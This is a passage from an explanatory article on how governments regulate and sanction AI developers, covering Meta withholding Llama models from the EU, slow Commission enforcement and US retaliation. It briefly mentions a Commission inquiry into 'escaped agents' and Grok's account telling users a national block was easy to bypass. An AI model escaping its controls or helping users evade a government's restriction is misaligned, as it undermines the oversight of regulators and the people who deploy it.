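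Malaysia has about 35 million people and much less leverage over X than the EU has. X still responded to it, perhaps because larger governments were making similar demands. A small country that wanted something unusual, such as changes to how a model discussed that country's politics, could expect more resistance.

Developers can also respond by withholding a product. In 2024 Meta blamed uncertain regulation for its decision not to release its new image-reading Llama models in the EU, and the Llama 3.2 licence barred European individuals and companies from using them. The EU avoided any risk from Meta offering the models there, but Europeans also lost the benefits. For the same reason, ordering a model off the market is an awkward sanction when hospitals and businesses already depend on it. If the Commission removed Fable 5, it would cut off European users just as the American order did in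 June.

Delay also helps the developer. Grok's image editor did most of its harm in about two weeks, while the Commission spent from August to December asking questions about the escaped agents and assessing the answers. The Commission could act faster in an emergency, but it would first need evidence of an infringement, and it has few people to collect it. Agence Europe reported that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety shortly before the powers took effect.

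Individuals can get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer in another country. Malaysia's block relied partly on the system that translates website names into internet addresses, so people could also avoid it by changing a setting. Grok's account on X remained available and posted a reply to a user saying the block was easy to bypass. A VPN can also bypass xAI's country limits, because the company infers users' locations from their internet addresses. A VPN cannot bypass a worldwide change, such as a new classifier that screens every request.

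Blocks work much better against organisations than against individuals, such as a teenager with a free VPN. A bank that used a forbidden model through a VPN would leave contracts, invoices and network records for its regulator to find, and its own lawyers would probably stop it first.

The developer's home state can also retaliate. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking other rules in the DSA. The US trade representative then threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming the French AI developer Mistral among them. The State Department also barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who helped create the DSA. When British ministers suggested in January that they might support a ban on X, a senior State Department official said the United States had not ruled out any response. Britain and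 the EU still opened their investigations of Grok on X that month, but neither blocked it.
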